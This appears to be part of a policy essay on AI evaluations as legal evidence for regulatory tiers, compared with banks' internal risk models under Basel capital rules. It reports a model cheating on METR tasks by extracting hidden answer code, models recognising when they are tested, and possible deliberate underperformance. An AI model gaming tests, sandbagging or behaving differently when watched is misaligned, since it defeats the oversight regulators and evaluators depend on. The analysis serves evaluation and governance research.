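A developer can raise its chance of a false clearance by choosing among evaluators' results, even if the evaluators are all honest. Suppose five evaluators each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and their errors are independent. A developer that hires one at random has a 10% chance of a false clearance. If it consults all five privately and publishes only the most favourable result, the chance rises to about 41% (1 − 0.9^5). Anthropic's condition that evaluators should generally be free to publish their concerns would make this harder, because the evaluators whose results were withheld could speak up.

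Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators, for instance by the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. It also proposes disclosure of financial interests, waiting periods before evaluators take jobs in the industry, and a common fund to pay for evaluations. The FRONTIER Act relies more on licensing, conflict-of-interest rules, and an annual report to Congress on whether IVOs remain independent. But the largest developers would still choose which IVO to hire, and because each IVO has its own approved methods, they could also choose among evaluation methods.

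ARI would route all fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotate verifiers and limit how much of a verifier's revenue may come from one developer. The limit would have to be fairly loose in such a small market. If only five developers needed verification, a verifier with no other business would get at least a fifth of its revenue from one of them. A common fund does little on its own if the developer still chooses its verifier.

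Having the government assign evaluators deals with that problem directly, but it requires enough qualified evaluators to choose from. In the last phase of ARI's plan, each developer picks one verifier for each kind of risk and the government assigns another. A marked difference between their findings prompts a review, and a verifier that acted in bad faith may lose its accreditation. Two verifiers can still share a blind spot, so ARI would have the government carry out some of the examinations in every field itself, which would give it results to compare with theirs.

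## How reliable AI evaluations are as legal evidence

Assigning evaluators at random, or paying them from a common fund, helps only if their tests can establish the facts on which legal tiers are based. A legal tier usually depends on a fact such as whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen. A test shows only how one version of the model performed on a chosen set of tasks, with the prompts and software the testers gave it.

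### High scores and low scores

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a success sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but no number of failures sets an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out the model's best performance. For example, a model that breaks into a well-protected test server can break into servers of that kind, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested badly.

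In one cybersecurity example, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, on a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a problem in steps. The model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. A regulator that had cleared the model based on the first result would have badly underestimated what it could do, even if the first testers had been honest and careful.

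The value of a low score as evidence depends on how often the test detects an ability that the model has. Suppose that, before testing, there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and the test never gives a false positive. If the test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present, a low score still leaves a 29% chance that the model has it (0.2 / 0.7). If the detection rate is 95%, that chance falls to about 5%. A regulator therefore needs the detection rate to interpret a low score, but nobody knows that rate for a new ability in a new model.

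This is why placing a model in a lower tier takes more evidence than placing it in a higher one. One success that another tester can reproduce may be enough to move a model up, but to move it down, the developer has to supply both a low score and a good reason to think that a determined user would not get a higher one.

High scores can mislead too, because the model may have seen the answers during training (contamination) or cheated. The tested task also differs from the harm itself, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another. A developer can therefore fairly challenge a high score by showing that the model memorized the solutions or that the task has little to do with making a weapon. A reviewer can check these replies much more easily than a claim that nobody will ever find a better prompt.

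### What a developer would have to justify

In a companion paper, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators make developers publish the assumptions behind their tests and defend each one before outside experts. For a model that already exists, three matter most:

1. **The threat models are complete.** The testers have thought of every route by which the model could contribute to the harm.
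2. **The proxy tasks are valid.** Testers can't ask anyone to make a real pathogen, so they use harmless substitutes. Failure on a substitute is reassuring only if a model that fails it must also fail at the real task.
3. **The elicitation is adequate.** The testers got about as much out of the model as the people they are worried about could.

The hypothetical translation company could fail on any of these. If its model does poorly on a multiple-choice biology exam, the model may know little biology, or it may never have learned to answer questions, in which case a short round of fine-tuning on questions and answers could change the result. The exam also doesn't test whether the model can help a user who needs a technical paper translated from a language they can't read. The company's threat model ought to cover this route to harm, which hardly depends on the model's knowledge of biology.

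Barnett and Thiergart think a developer could in principle justify all three assumptions for misuse by people. The testers would need advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training and the right to fine-tune it. Those advantages disappear if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify the assumptions for harm that an AI system causes on its own initiative, because the system might use abilities that no human tester knows how to draw out.

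Industry guidance is less demanding about elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* advises developers to match their effort to what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources. Because outsiders often find better prompts and tools soon after a release, it also suggests leaving a buffer for better techniques or treating results as valid only for a limited time. If that is right, a legal clearance based on a low score should expire after a set period.

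Some choices in designing a test have no correct answer. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pattern Labs, describes a test of whether a model can find security weaknesses in code. With internet access, the model might look up a known weakness, so the test would not show whether it can discover a new one. Without access, the test no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers are online. Two honest evaluators could choose differently and report different abilities for the same model.

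Forecasts, such as those the EU accepts from providers that notify before training, need even more assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart list seven, including that milder warning-sign abilities always appear before the dangerous ones and that the gap between them is wide enough for someone to notice. They argue that nobody can justify either of these today, and that forecasters have no track record. These problems matter less for a model well behind the leaders, since earlier models of similar strength give some idea of what to expect. Near the frontier, the European Commission would be wise to treat any clearance based on a forecast as provisional until it has the finished model's results.

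Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. Under a default tier, the stricter duties would instead continue to apply to the model, and the developer could try again. This milder response makes their list of assumptions easier to adopt, because Barnett and Thiergart say developers can't currently defend many of them, and a law that stopped every such developer would stop most of the industry.

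### One model, several scores

An evaluation score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that presents tasks to a model and controls what it can remember. One example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, though it doesn't test for dangerous capabilities. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with two harnesses, both published on the same day in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with the other harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

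The higher score also cost less to obtain, about $19,000 against $26,000, so a large testing budget doesn't prove that elicitation was good. Extra reasoning didn't make up for the difference either. Astra still reached 96.7% on the second harness with reasoning switched off. On the standard harness, it scored lower at the low reasoning setting (17.5%) than with no reasoning (35.2%), so a tester can't assume that a higher setting gives a better result.

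OpenAI had found the cause in July, while investigating the poor results of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of a long game. Fixing both problems raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI investigated because the low score puzzled it, and it had a commercial interest in a higher one. If a score of 13.3% had kept the model in a tier with lighter legal requirements, OpenAI would have had a strong incentive not to fix the harness.

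A regulator might still want both numbers. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it compares all developers' models under the same conditions, which the EU also needs when it asks whether a model matches the most advanced ones. The better harness is more suitable for judging what a model could do in an attacker's hands. Scores from the two harnesses shouldn't be compared with each other. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including through TNW's own coverage, though only the second figure came from the standard harness. A provider could make the same mistake in a legal filing, making its model look more or less capable than others as suited its case.

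The scoring rules matter as much as the set-up. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the result under two other rules. The last column of the table applies a hypothetical law that puts any model with a horizon of 100 hours or more in the strict tier.

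| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Result under a 100-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lower tier |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Lower tier by the estimate, strict tier if the whole interval must be below 100 |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Strict tier |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust, and the largest is far outside the range its tasks can measure. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress. A court would notice that the measurement had failed and that some of the evidence used instead came from OpenAI, the model's developer, even though METR's conclusion may well be sound expert judgement.

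How to score cheating depends on the legal question. Cheating doesn't show that a model can do a week's programming, so METR has good reason to count it as failure. But if a tier is based on cyberattacks, a model that finds a hole in its test environment has demonstrated a relevant ability. Gekker and colleagues say experts should agree on thresholds while they design an evaluation, rather than argue about them after seeing the results. The rule for scoring cheating should also be set in advance, because once the results are in, everyone knows which tier each rule would put the model in.

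### Models that recognise a test

Many models can tell when someone is testing them, an ability known as evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

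Those figures come from asking the models directly, so they show that models can recognise a test when prompted, not that they think about it unprompted or act on it. Some models do think about it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model said it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. They treat this share as a lower bound on how often the model notices, since it may notice without saying so.

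The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. In several experiments that Li and colleagues review, the model's safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness. But Knecht and colleagues, cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

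For legal purposes, the problem is worst for tests of how a model tends to behave, such as whether it would deceive its users. A model might behave well because it recognises the test, or badly because it recognises that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. Tests of ability are less affected, because a model that passes has shown the ability even if it recognised the test. But a model might deliberately underperform, so a developer relying on a low score should have to show that the model was trying to do well.

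*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals its developers intended. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. Declining was the honest response, and a law should provide for it. A cautious default does so by leaving the model in its tier when the evaluator can't give a verdict.

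### Benchmarks in the default itself

Basing the default on a benchmark instead of compute, as the first version of SB 1047 partly did, would build the same weaknesses into the default. Benchmarks also become outdated sooner than compute thresholds.

FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later recorded 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, which OpenAI rounds to 98%. A law that put every model scoring above 50% in the strict tier would have covered no models at first, and by the end it could no longer have used the test to distinguish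 a strong model from a stronger one.

Part of that rise came from changes to the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and deleted 7, or 19 of the original 50. Scores rose for all models while the rankings stayed much the same, which suggests that the errors had mostly penalised correct answers. The launch score and Astra's are therefore not strictly comparable. Under the invented law, a model could also have moved into the strict tier because Epoch had fixed its answer key.

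Smaller corrections can have the same effect near a threshold. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that in January 2026 Epoch found errors in the grading of one problem and the wording of another, and adjusted several models' scores. With 48 problems in use, each is worth about two percentage points.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of why this keeps happening. They express how well a question separates the leading models as

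discriminating power = φ(difficulty − frontier ability) × (1 − exposure)

Here φ is a function that peaks when the difference is zero, and exposure runs from 0 to 1 according to how far models or their developers have already seen or prepared for the question. A question that all leading models can answer, or that they all fail, provides almost no information. As models improve, the useful questions are increasingly the hardest, which only a few expensive experts can write, so keeping a benchmark informative costs more. This is theory, and the shape of φ was chosen because it seemed reasonable, but FrontierMath's short life fits the theory well.

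An EU provider can't use a saturated benchmark to show that its model is behind the leaders. If its own model and the leading ones all score near 98%, the benchmark can't show a gap even if there is a large one.

Esposito and Zhang recommend that benchmark makers publish their procedures but keep the questions secret and replace them regularly. Secrecy creates a legal difficulty, because a company that faces heavier duties as a result of a test will want to see what its model got right or wrong. One possible compromise is to share only some of the problems, as FrontierMath does. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, while Epoch withholds the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones, so there was no sign that access had helped.

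Coding benchmarks have had similar trouble, including one with a direct role in a safety framework. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that human reviewers had checked. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that software engineering ability was a key part of the Medium risk level for autonomy in the company's Preparedness Framework at the time. Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped using the benchmark after auditing 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these problems, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

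The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model kept failing them. The faulty ones number about 82, or 16% of the full benchmark. That still matters in law, because a threshold set at 90% might have been out of reach for any model that solved the problems honestly. In over a third of the audited problems, the automatic check required particular details and could reject a working solution. Faults like these make a model look less capable than it is, so it is more likely to be wrongly cleared. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another popular coding benchmark, are also broken.

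### Repeating tests and running human trials

Evaluations are still useful, and repeating them independently catches many of the simpler errors, including bad luck and faulty harnesses. When Epoch tested GPT-5 Pro on FrontierMath Tier 4 in two set-ups, the model scored 13% both times but solved partly different problems, so the two runs together solved 17%. A regulator worried about what a user might achieve through repeated attempts should give more weight to the combined figure. But repetition doesn't correct an error that every tester makes, such as overlooking the same threat.

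Repeating an evaluation also requires sufficient access and freedom to report the results. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it had a version without the usual guardrails and could read the model's raw reasoning. But it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it told readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. An evaluation meant to decide a legal tier should go to the regulator whether or not the developer approves it.

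The most direct evidence comes from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without one. This removes some of the guesswork about proxies, because the trial measures what people can do in a laboratory rather than how a model answers questions about it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) is the largest public example in biology. It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had access to the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, and the other 76 people had only the internet. Participants in both groups worked alone on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus.

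Four people with AI access completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). This was surprising given how well the same models did on biology exams, and it is a good reason not to treat a high exam score as proof of danger. But the people with AI got further on average and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

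The trial ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions, and took up more than 22,000 hours of participants' time, but it was still too small. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish. Fewer did, which left only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, a trial would need around 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. The work ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out the following February.

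Elicitation is a problem here too. The participants had four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access never showed a model a photograph of their work. Better-prepared users might have got more out of it. The researchers caution against using their figures to estimate the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum considers such trials too expensive to run for every model and suggests running them periodically to gauge the risk from the technology as a whole. That seems the better use for them, and it would suit a regulator with its own funding. However, the results would apply to a new model only to the extent that it resembled the models tested.

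With an interval as wide as 0.74 to 2.62, the outcome would probably depend on who has the burden of proof. Suppose the law places a model in the strict tier if it at least doubles a novice's chance of success. A developer that had to show its model is below that level would fail because the interval extends above 2, and a regulator that had to show the model reaches it would also fail because the interval includes no effect.

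## Bank capital: standard formulas and banks' own risk models

Since the 1990s, supervisors have let banks use their own risk models in place of standard formulas. Economists have compared the models' estimates with one another and with the losses that followed, which makes this the most detailed record of such a substitution. A bank can start checking its predictions of trading losses the next day, whereas a dangerous ability that an AI evaluation misses may not become apparent for years.

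### Capital and risk weights

Most of the money a bank lends is borrowed, much of it from depositors. The rest comes from shareholders and is the bank's capital. A bank that has lent €100 million, including €8 million from shareholders, can lose €8 million before its depositors and other lenders lose anything. The bank lends out its capital along with the rest of the money rather than keeping it in a vault.

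Shareholders often prefer to put less of their own money into a bank, because the same profit is then a higher return on it. Deposit insurance and the prospect of a government rescue strengthen that preference, since other people would bear part of a large loss. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) describes capital rules as a way to make banks bear more of the cost of their own failures.

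In 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, agreed the first international rules, now known as Basel I. Its members then put them into national law. The rules give each asset a risk weight and require

capital = 8% × sum of (amount of each asset × its risk weight)

A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of its assets, each multiplied by a risk weight. Basel I had only a few weights, from 0% to 100%. Ordinary company loans had a weight of 100%, so a bank needed €8 million of capital for €100 million of them. Home mortgages had a weight of 50%, so the same amount required €4 million. A loan to a solid manufacturer had the same weight as a loan to a failing one. As Behn and colleagues note, critics soon objected that a bank could pick the riskier asset within a category and earn more on the same capital.

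Later rules let banks choose between two methods. Under the standardised approach, which is the default, the regulator sets the weights or a simple formula for them. Under an internal model approach, the bank estimates the risk itself, and its estimate replaces the standard figure once the supervisor has approved the model. The regulator still decides how much capital a given amount of risk requires.

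### Trading models and the 250-day test

Trading was the first business in which the Basel Committee accepted internal models, under an amendment published in January 1996. A bank had to calculate its value-at-risk, the loss that it should exceed only rarely over a set period. The rules specified 99% confidence and ten days, so a bank with a value-at-risk of €10 million expected to lose more than that in only one ten-day period out of a hundred. Its capital requirement was the larger of the latest value-at-risk and

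multiplier × average value-at-risk over the previous 60 trading days

The multiplier was at least three, so a bank with an average of €10 million needed at least €30 million in capital, which left a wide margin for errors in the model.

The multiplier rose if the model performed badly in back-testing, which compares its earlier predictions with actual results. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sets out the procedure. Each day the bank compares its trading result with the model's one-day value-at-risk, and a loss larger than that figure counts as an exception. Every quarter, the bank counts the exceptions over the past twelve months, or about 250 trading days.

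The test uses one-day figures, although the capital requirement uses ten-day ones, because a trading portfolio can change completely in ten days. Even one day's result can be misleading, for instance when customer fees hide a trading loss that the model failed to predict. The Committee therefore urged banks to run the test both on their actual results and on the results they would have had if they had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged.

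A correct model should average 250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions a year. Because chance can give a correct model more exceptions or a poor model fewer, the Committee used three zones. In the green zone, with 0 to 4 exceptions, the multiplier stays at three. In the yellow zone, with 5 to 9, it normally rises by between 0.40 and 0.85. In the red zone, with 10 or more, it rises to four.

The Committee calculated the chance that a model falls into each zone, given the share of daily results it actually covers and assuming that exceptions on different days are independent.

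| True coverage | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | Under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19% | 81% |

The test catches bad models much better than slightly optimistic ones. A model with 98% coverage will pass without comment nearly half the time, and a 97% model will usually avoid the red zone. These shortfalls in coverage look small, but if trading results follow a normal distribution, a correct value-at-risk is nearly 25% higher than one that covers only 97% of days.

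The Committee acknowledged that no single pass mark could avoid both kinds of error. In doubtful yellow-zone cases, the supervisor should presume that the multiplier will rise unless the bank shows that its model is fundamentally sound. The bank might show, for example, that all its exceptions came from one burst of market turmoil that hardly any model would have predicted. Its case would be much weaker if it had left out an overseas office's positions or divided by 250 instead of 225. In the red zone, the multiplier rises almost automatically, with exceptions only in extraordinary circumstances.

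These rules require a bank to hold more capital when its model is wrong more often. A bank with an average value-at-risk of €10 million would need €36.5 million after seven exceptions and €40 million after ten. In the most serious cases, the supervisor could also withdraw permission to use the model. A better record can bring the multiplier back down, so the bank has a reason to fix the model as well as to argue about it.

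### Internal ratings for loans

Basel II, agreed in 2004, extended internal models to loans, which make up most of an ordinary bank's business. Under the simpler "foundation" version, the bank estimates each borrower's probability of default within a year. The regulator supplies standard values for the loss given default, which is the share of the money owed that the bank would not get back, and the exposure at default, which is how much the borrower would owe at the time of default. The "advanced" version lets the bank estimate all three.

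The bank enters its estimates in a formula that the regulator controls. For a company loan, the capital needed per euro lent is

LGD × [N((N⁻¹(PD) + √R × N⁻¹(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × maturity adjustment

PD is the probability of default and LGD is the loss given default. N is the cumulative normal distribution, and R measures how strongly borrowers tend to default together. The first term in the square brackets is the default rate in a year so bad that only one in a thousand should be worse. The formula subtracts the average default rate because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses from their provisions and income.

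Suppose a company has a 1% probability of default, and the bank uses the standard loss given default of 45% and a maturity of two and a half years. In a one-in-a-thousand bad year, about 14% of such companies would default. The formula gives 0.45 × (0.14 − 0.01), or roughly 5.9% of the loan, and the maturity adjustment raises this to about 7.4%. A €10 million loan therefore needs about €740,000 of capital, compared with €800,000 under a standard risk weight of 100%. The bank estimates the probability of default itself, and an estimate of 0.25% would reduce the requirement to about €400,000.

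Banks can't test that number as easily as a value-at-risk estimate. The median estimate in Behn and colleagues' data was 0.38%, so a bank with 1,000 such borrowers would expect about four defaults a year. If it had five, the true rate might be higher or the bank might have been unlucky. Defaults also cluster in recessions, so adding borrowers improves the test less than adding trading days does. It can take many years to show that an estimate is a quarter too low.

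German supervisors checked the models before approving them. A bank had to have used a model internally for at least three years and had to supply data on past loans. It submitted a plan for moving its portfolios to the new approach one at a time, and could not move individual loans back. It had to validate each model annually and correct it if its estimates did not fit actual defaults. But Behn and colleagues report that many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. A supervisor could check that a bank had a respectable method but could not tell whether each modelling choice slightly favoured the bank.

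### Different answers for the same assets

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee gave banks identical hypothetical portfolios and compared their results. In its trading study, published in January 2013, 15 large banks modelled the same positions, and their implied capital requirements for the most diversified portfolio ranged from about €13 million to about €34 million. Some of the spread arose because supervisors had set different multipliers for different banks.

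The loan study followed in July 2013 and included 32 international banks. The Committee estimated that differences in modelling could move a capital ratio (a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets) of 10% to as low as 8% or as high as 12%, although for most of the banks the effect was within one percentage point. The study attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to differences in what they owned.

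Two competent teams can disagree about a borrower, particularly one of a type that rarely defaults, so differences between banks' estimates don't by themselves show dishonesty. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, compared how nine large US banks rated the same syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly. The banks' estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically high or low on the probability of default. Systematic differences were more common in loss given default, the share of a loan lost if the borrower defaults. This may partly be because some banks are better at recovering money from a failed borrower.

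Large differences in the capital that banks hold against the same risk are a problem for a regulator, even when they result from honest disagreement about the risk. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. More data and common definitions can reduce honest disagreement, but a bank that benefits from a low estimate can adopt both and still choose the lower of two defensible figures.

### Lower estimates where they save capital

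Behn and colleagues separated the effect of the incentive from the difficulty of the task. Their data cover 1,603 German banks from 2008 to 2012. Forty-five of these banks applied to use internal ratings and moved their portfolios over in stages. Two banks could therefore estimate the chance that the same company would default in the next year, while only one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement because the other bank's portfolio was still waiting for approval.

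For the same company in the same year, estimates of default probability were 22% to 29% lower when they affected capital requirements than when they did not. At the median, this reduced the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%. The companies were no safer than the higher estimates suggested. Across the whole sample, loans under internal ratings had an average estimated default probability of 1.8%, but actual default rates of 2.1% to 3.0% a year. Loans still under the standardised approach had a higher average estimate, 2.6%, but lower actual default rates, 1.9% to 2.6% a year.

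Banks also charged more interest on the loans they rated as safer, an average of 8.8% compared with 7.9%. This suggests that someone in the bank knew about the risk, even though the figures sent to the supervisor did not include it. Behn and colleagues calculate that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. They call this a back-of-the-envelope figure, and it covers a period that included a severe recession. But the gap persisted through the recovery, so the recession cannot fully explain it.

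According to the paper's appendix, the models approved first were better than the waiting ones at telling which borrowers would default, but they underestimated the overall level of risk. A supervisor who judged a model by how well it ranked borrowers would have had good reason to approve it, yet the bank would still have held too little capital.

Behn and colleagues found no significant drop in estimates when an existing loan moved to the new approach, so the banks do not seem to have lowered their estimates on the day the rules changed. Underestimation was worse in new lending. For loans made in the year after the reform, estimates fell short of actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and one point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before. Underestimation was also greater under the advanced version, which gave banks more discretion. Behn and colleagues think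 banks made the most of that discretion, but they do not allege fraud and concede that other explanations are possible.

Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, looked for the same incentive in the United States. They compared the default estimates that 15 large banks reported for 14,870 syndicated loans and credit lines between 2010 and 2013 with the median estimate among the banks sharing each loan. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median, and another's averaged 69% above it.

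Banks with less capital estimated lower default risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower went with a default estimate about 0.07 percentage points lower. The gap between banks at opposite extremes reached one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted assets by 33%. The link held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and it was weaker for publicly traded borrowers, where more information leaves banks less discretion. Both findings suggest that the link doesn't simply reflect bolder banks holding less capital and worrying less about borrowers. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained less of the interest they charged.

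The study has limits. It compares each bank's estimates only with those of other banks, so it can show that they are lower than its peers' but not that they are wrong. Some of the 15 banks were still on trial runs, and their estimates did not yet count towards their official requirements.

The two papers also disagree about where the bias is greatest. Behn and colleagues find the strongest underestimation for safe borrowers, and explain that a small cut in a low default probability saves a lot of capital. Plosser and Santos find the strongest effect for risky borrowers, because a bank has to cut a high probability further to save as much, they explain. Both explanations rely on the shape of the same Basel formula, so neither pattern should be treated as strong separate evidence of a motive. Part of the disagreement may come from units, since the first paper measures proportional differences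 and the second measures differences in percentage points. Comparisons of the same borrower at different banks are much better evidence.

### JPMorgan's new model and the European review

In January 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office held a large and growing position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The position had helped push the bank over its value-at-risk limit. At the end of the month, the office adopted a new model, which cut its reported value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million, according to a 2013 report by a US Senate subcommittee.

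The bank's own inquiry found that staff ran the model through spreadsheets and copied figures in by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The bank's internal reviewers had approved the model despite knowing of weaknesses in how it worked. In May the bank went back to the old model and raised the office's average figure for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The losses eventually exceeded $6 billion.

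The bank used the lower figure for internal limits and reported it in its accounts, so the affair is only indirect evidence about capital rules. But it shows why counting exceptions is not enough. The bank used the model for about 70 trading days, and a correct 99% model would average less than one exception over that period. A bank-wide count can also miss losses in one office if other offices make money on the same day. A model change that halves the measured risk while the positions stay the same should prompt a review before anybody relies on it.

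The European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, carried out the most thorough official check. Its targeted review of internal models ran from 2016 to 2021 and included 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. The investigators reported more than 5,800 shortcomings. Correcting them raised the risk-weighted assets covered by the models by about 12%, or €275 billion. Supervisors had already approved these models, some of them years earlier, so the result is as much evidence about the first round of approvals as about the banks. The ECB still concluded that banks could keep using internal models once they had made the corrections.

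### The floor and the stricter tests

The Basel Committee completed its main response in December 2017. It kept internal models but limited how much capital they could save. Under the output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets are

the larger of (result using internal models) and (72.5% × result using standardised approaches)

Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of 100 under the standardised approaches and 50 under its own models. The floor means it must use 72.5. At 8%, its capital requirement is 5.8, compared with 4 under its own models and 8 under the standardised approaches. If its models had produced 80, the floor would have had no effect.

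The floor guards against large errors better than against moderate ones. Suppose an unbiased model would give 90 and the bank's actual model gives 76.5, which is 15% lower and within the range that Behn and colleagues found. That is still above the floor of 72.5, so the bank keeps the full reduction. Supervisors therefore still have to check the models, although the floor limits how far a biased model can lower a bank's capital requirement.

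The floor also applies to the bank's total, not to each portfolio. A bank's own models might lower one portfolio's weight from 60 to 20 and raise another's from 40 to 55. The total of 75 is above the floor, even though the first portfolio has only a third of its standard weight. This lets the bank use accurate models that happen to give low results, but a cautious model's high result can also offset a bad model's low one.

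When the floor sets a bank's capital requirement, a better risk model no longer lowers that requirement. The bank may then prefer loans that are riskier than their standard weights imply, because its own estimate of the extra risk no longer affects how much capital it must hold. The quality of the standard formula therefore still matters a great deal.

The Committee stopped banks from using their own models for some risks. One was operational risk, which covers losses from fraud, lawsuits, system failures and similar events. Banks had been using a few decades of records to estimate the operational losses of a one-in-a-thousand year, and the largest losses were too rare to check those estimates against. The 2017 rules replace the models with a standard formula based mainly on the bank's income and, in some countries, its past losses. The Committee also stopped banks from using their own estimates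 of how much they would lose if a large company or another bank defaulted, and set a minimum default probability of 0.05% for company loans.

Banks may still use their own models for trading risk, but the models must pass more tests. The main measure is now expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, which reflects the size of extreme losses as well as their frequency. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* covers back-testing at the level of the trading desk, a group of traders with its own strategy and accounts. A desk must use the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99% confidence, or more than 30 at 97.5%. These limits are generous, since a correct model would average 2.5 and about six exceptions respectively. With stricter limits, a bank with dozens of desks would regularly see good ones fail.

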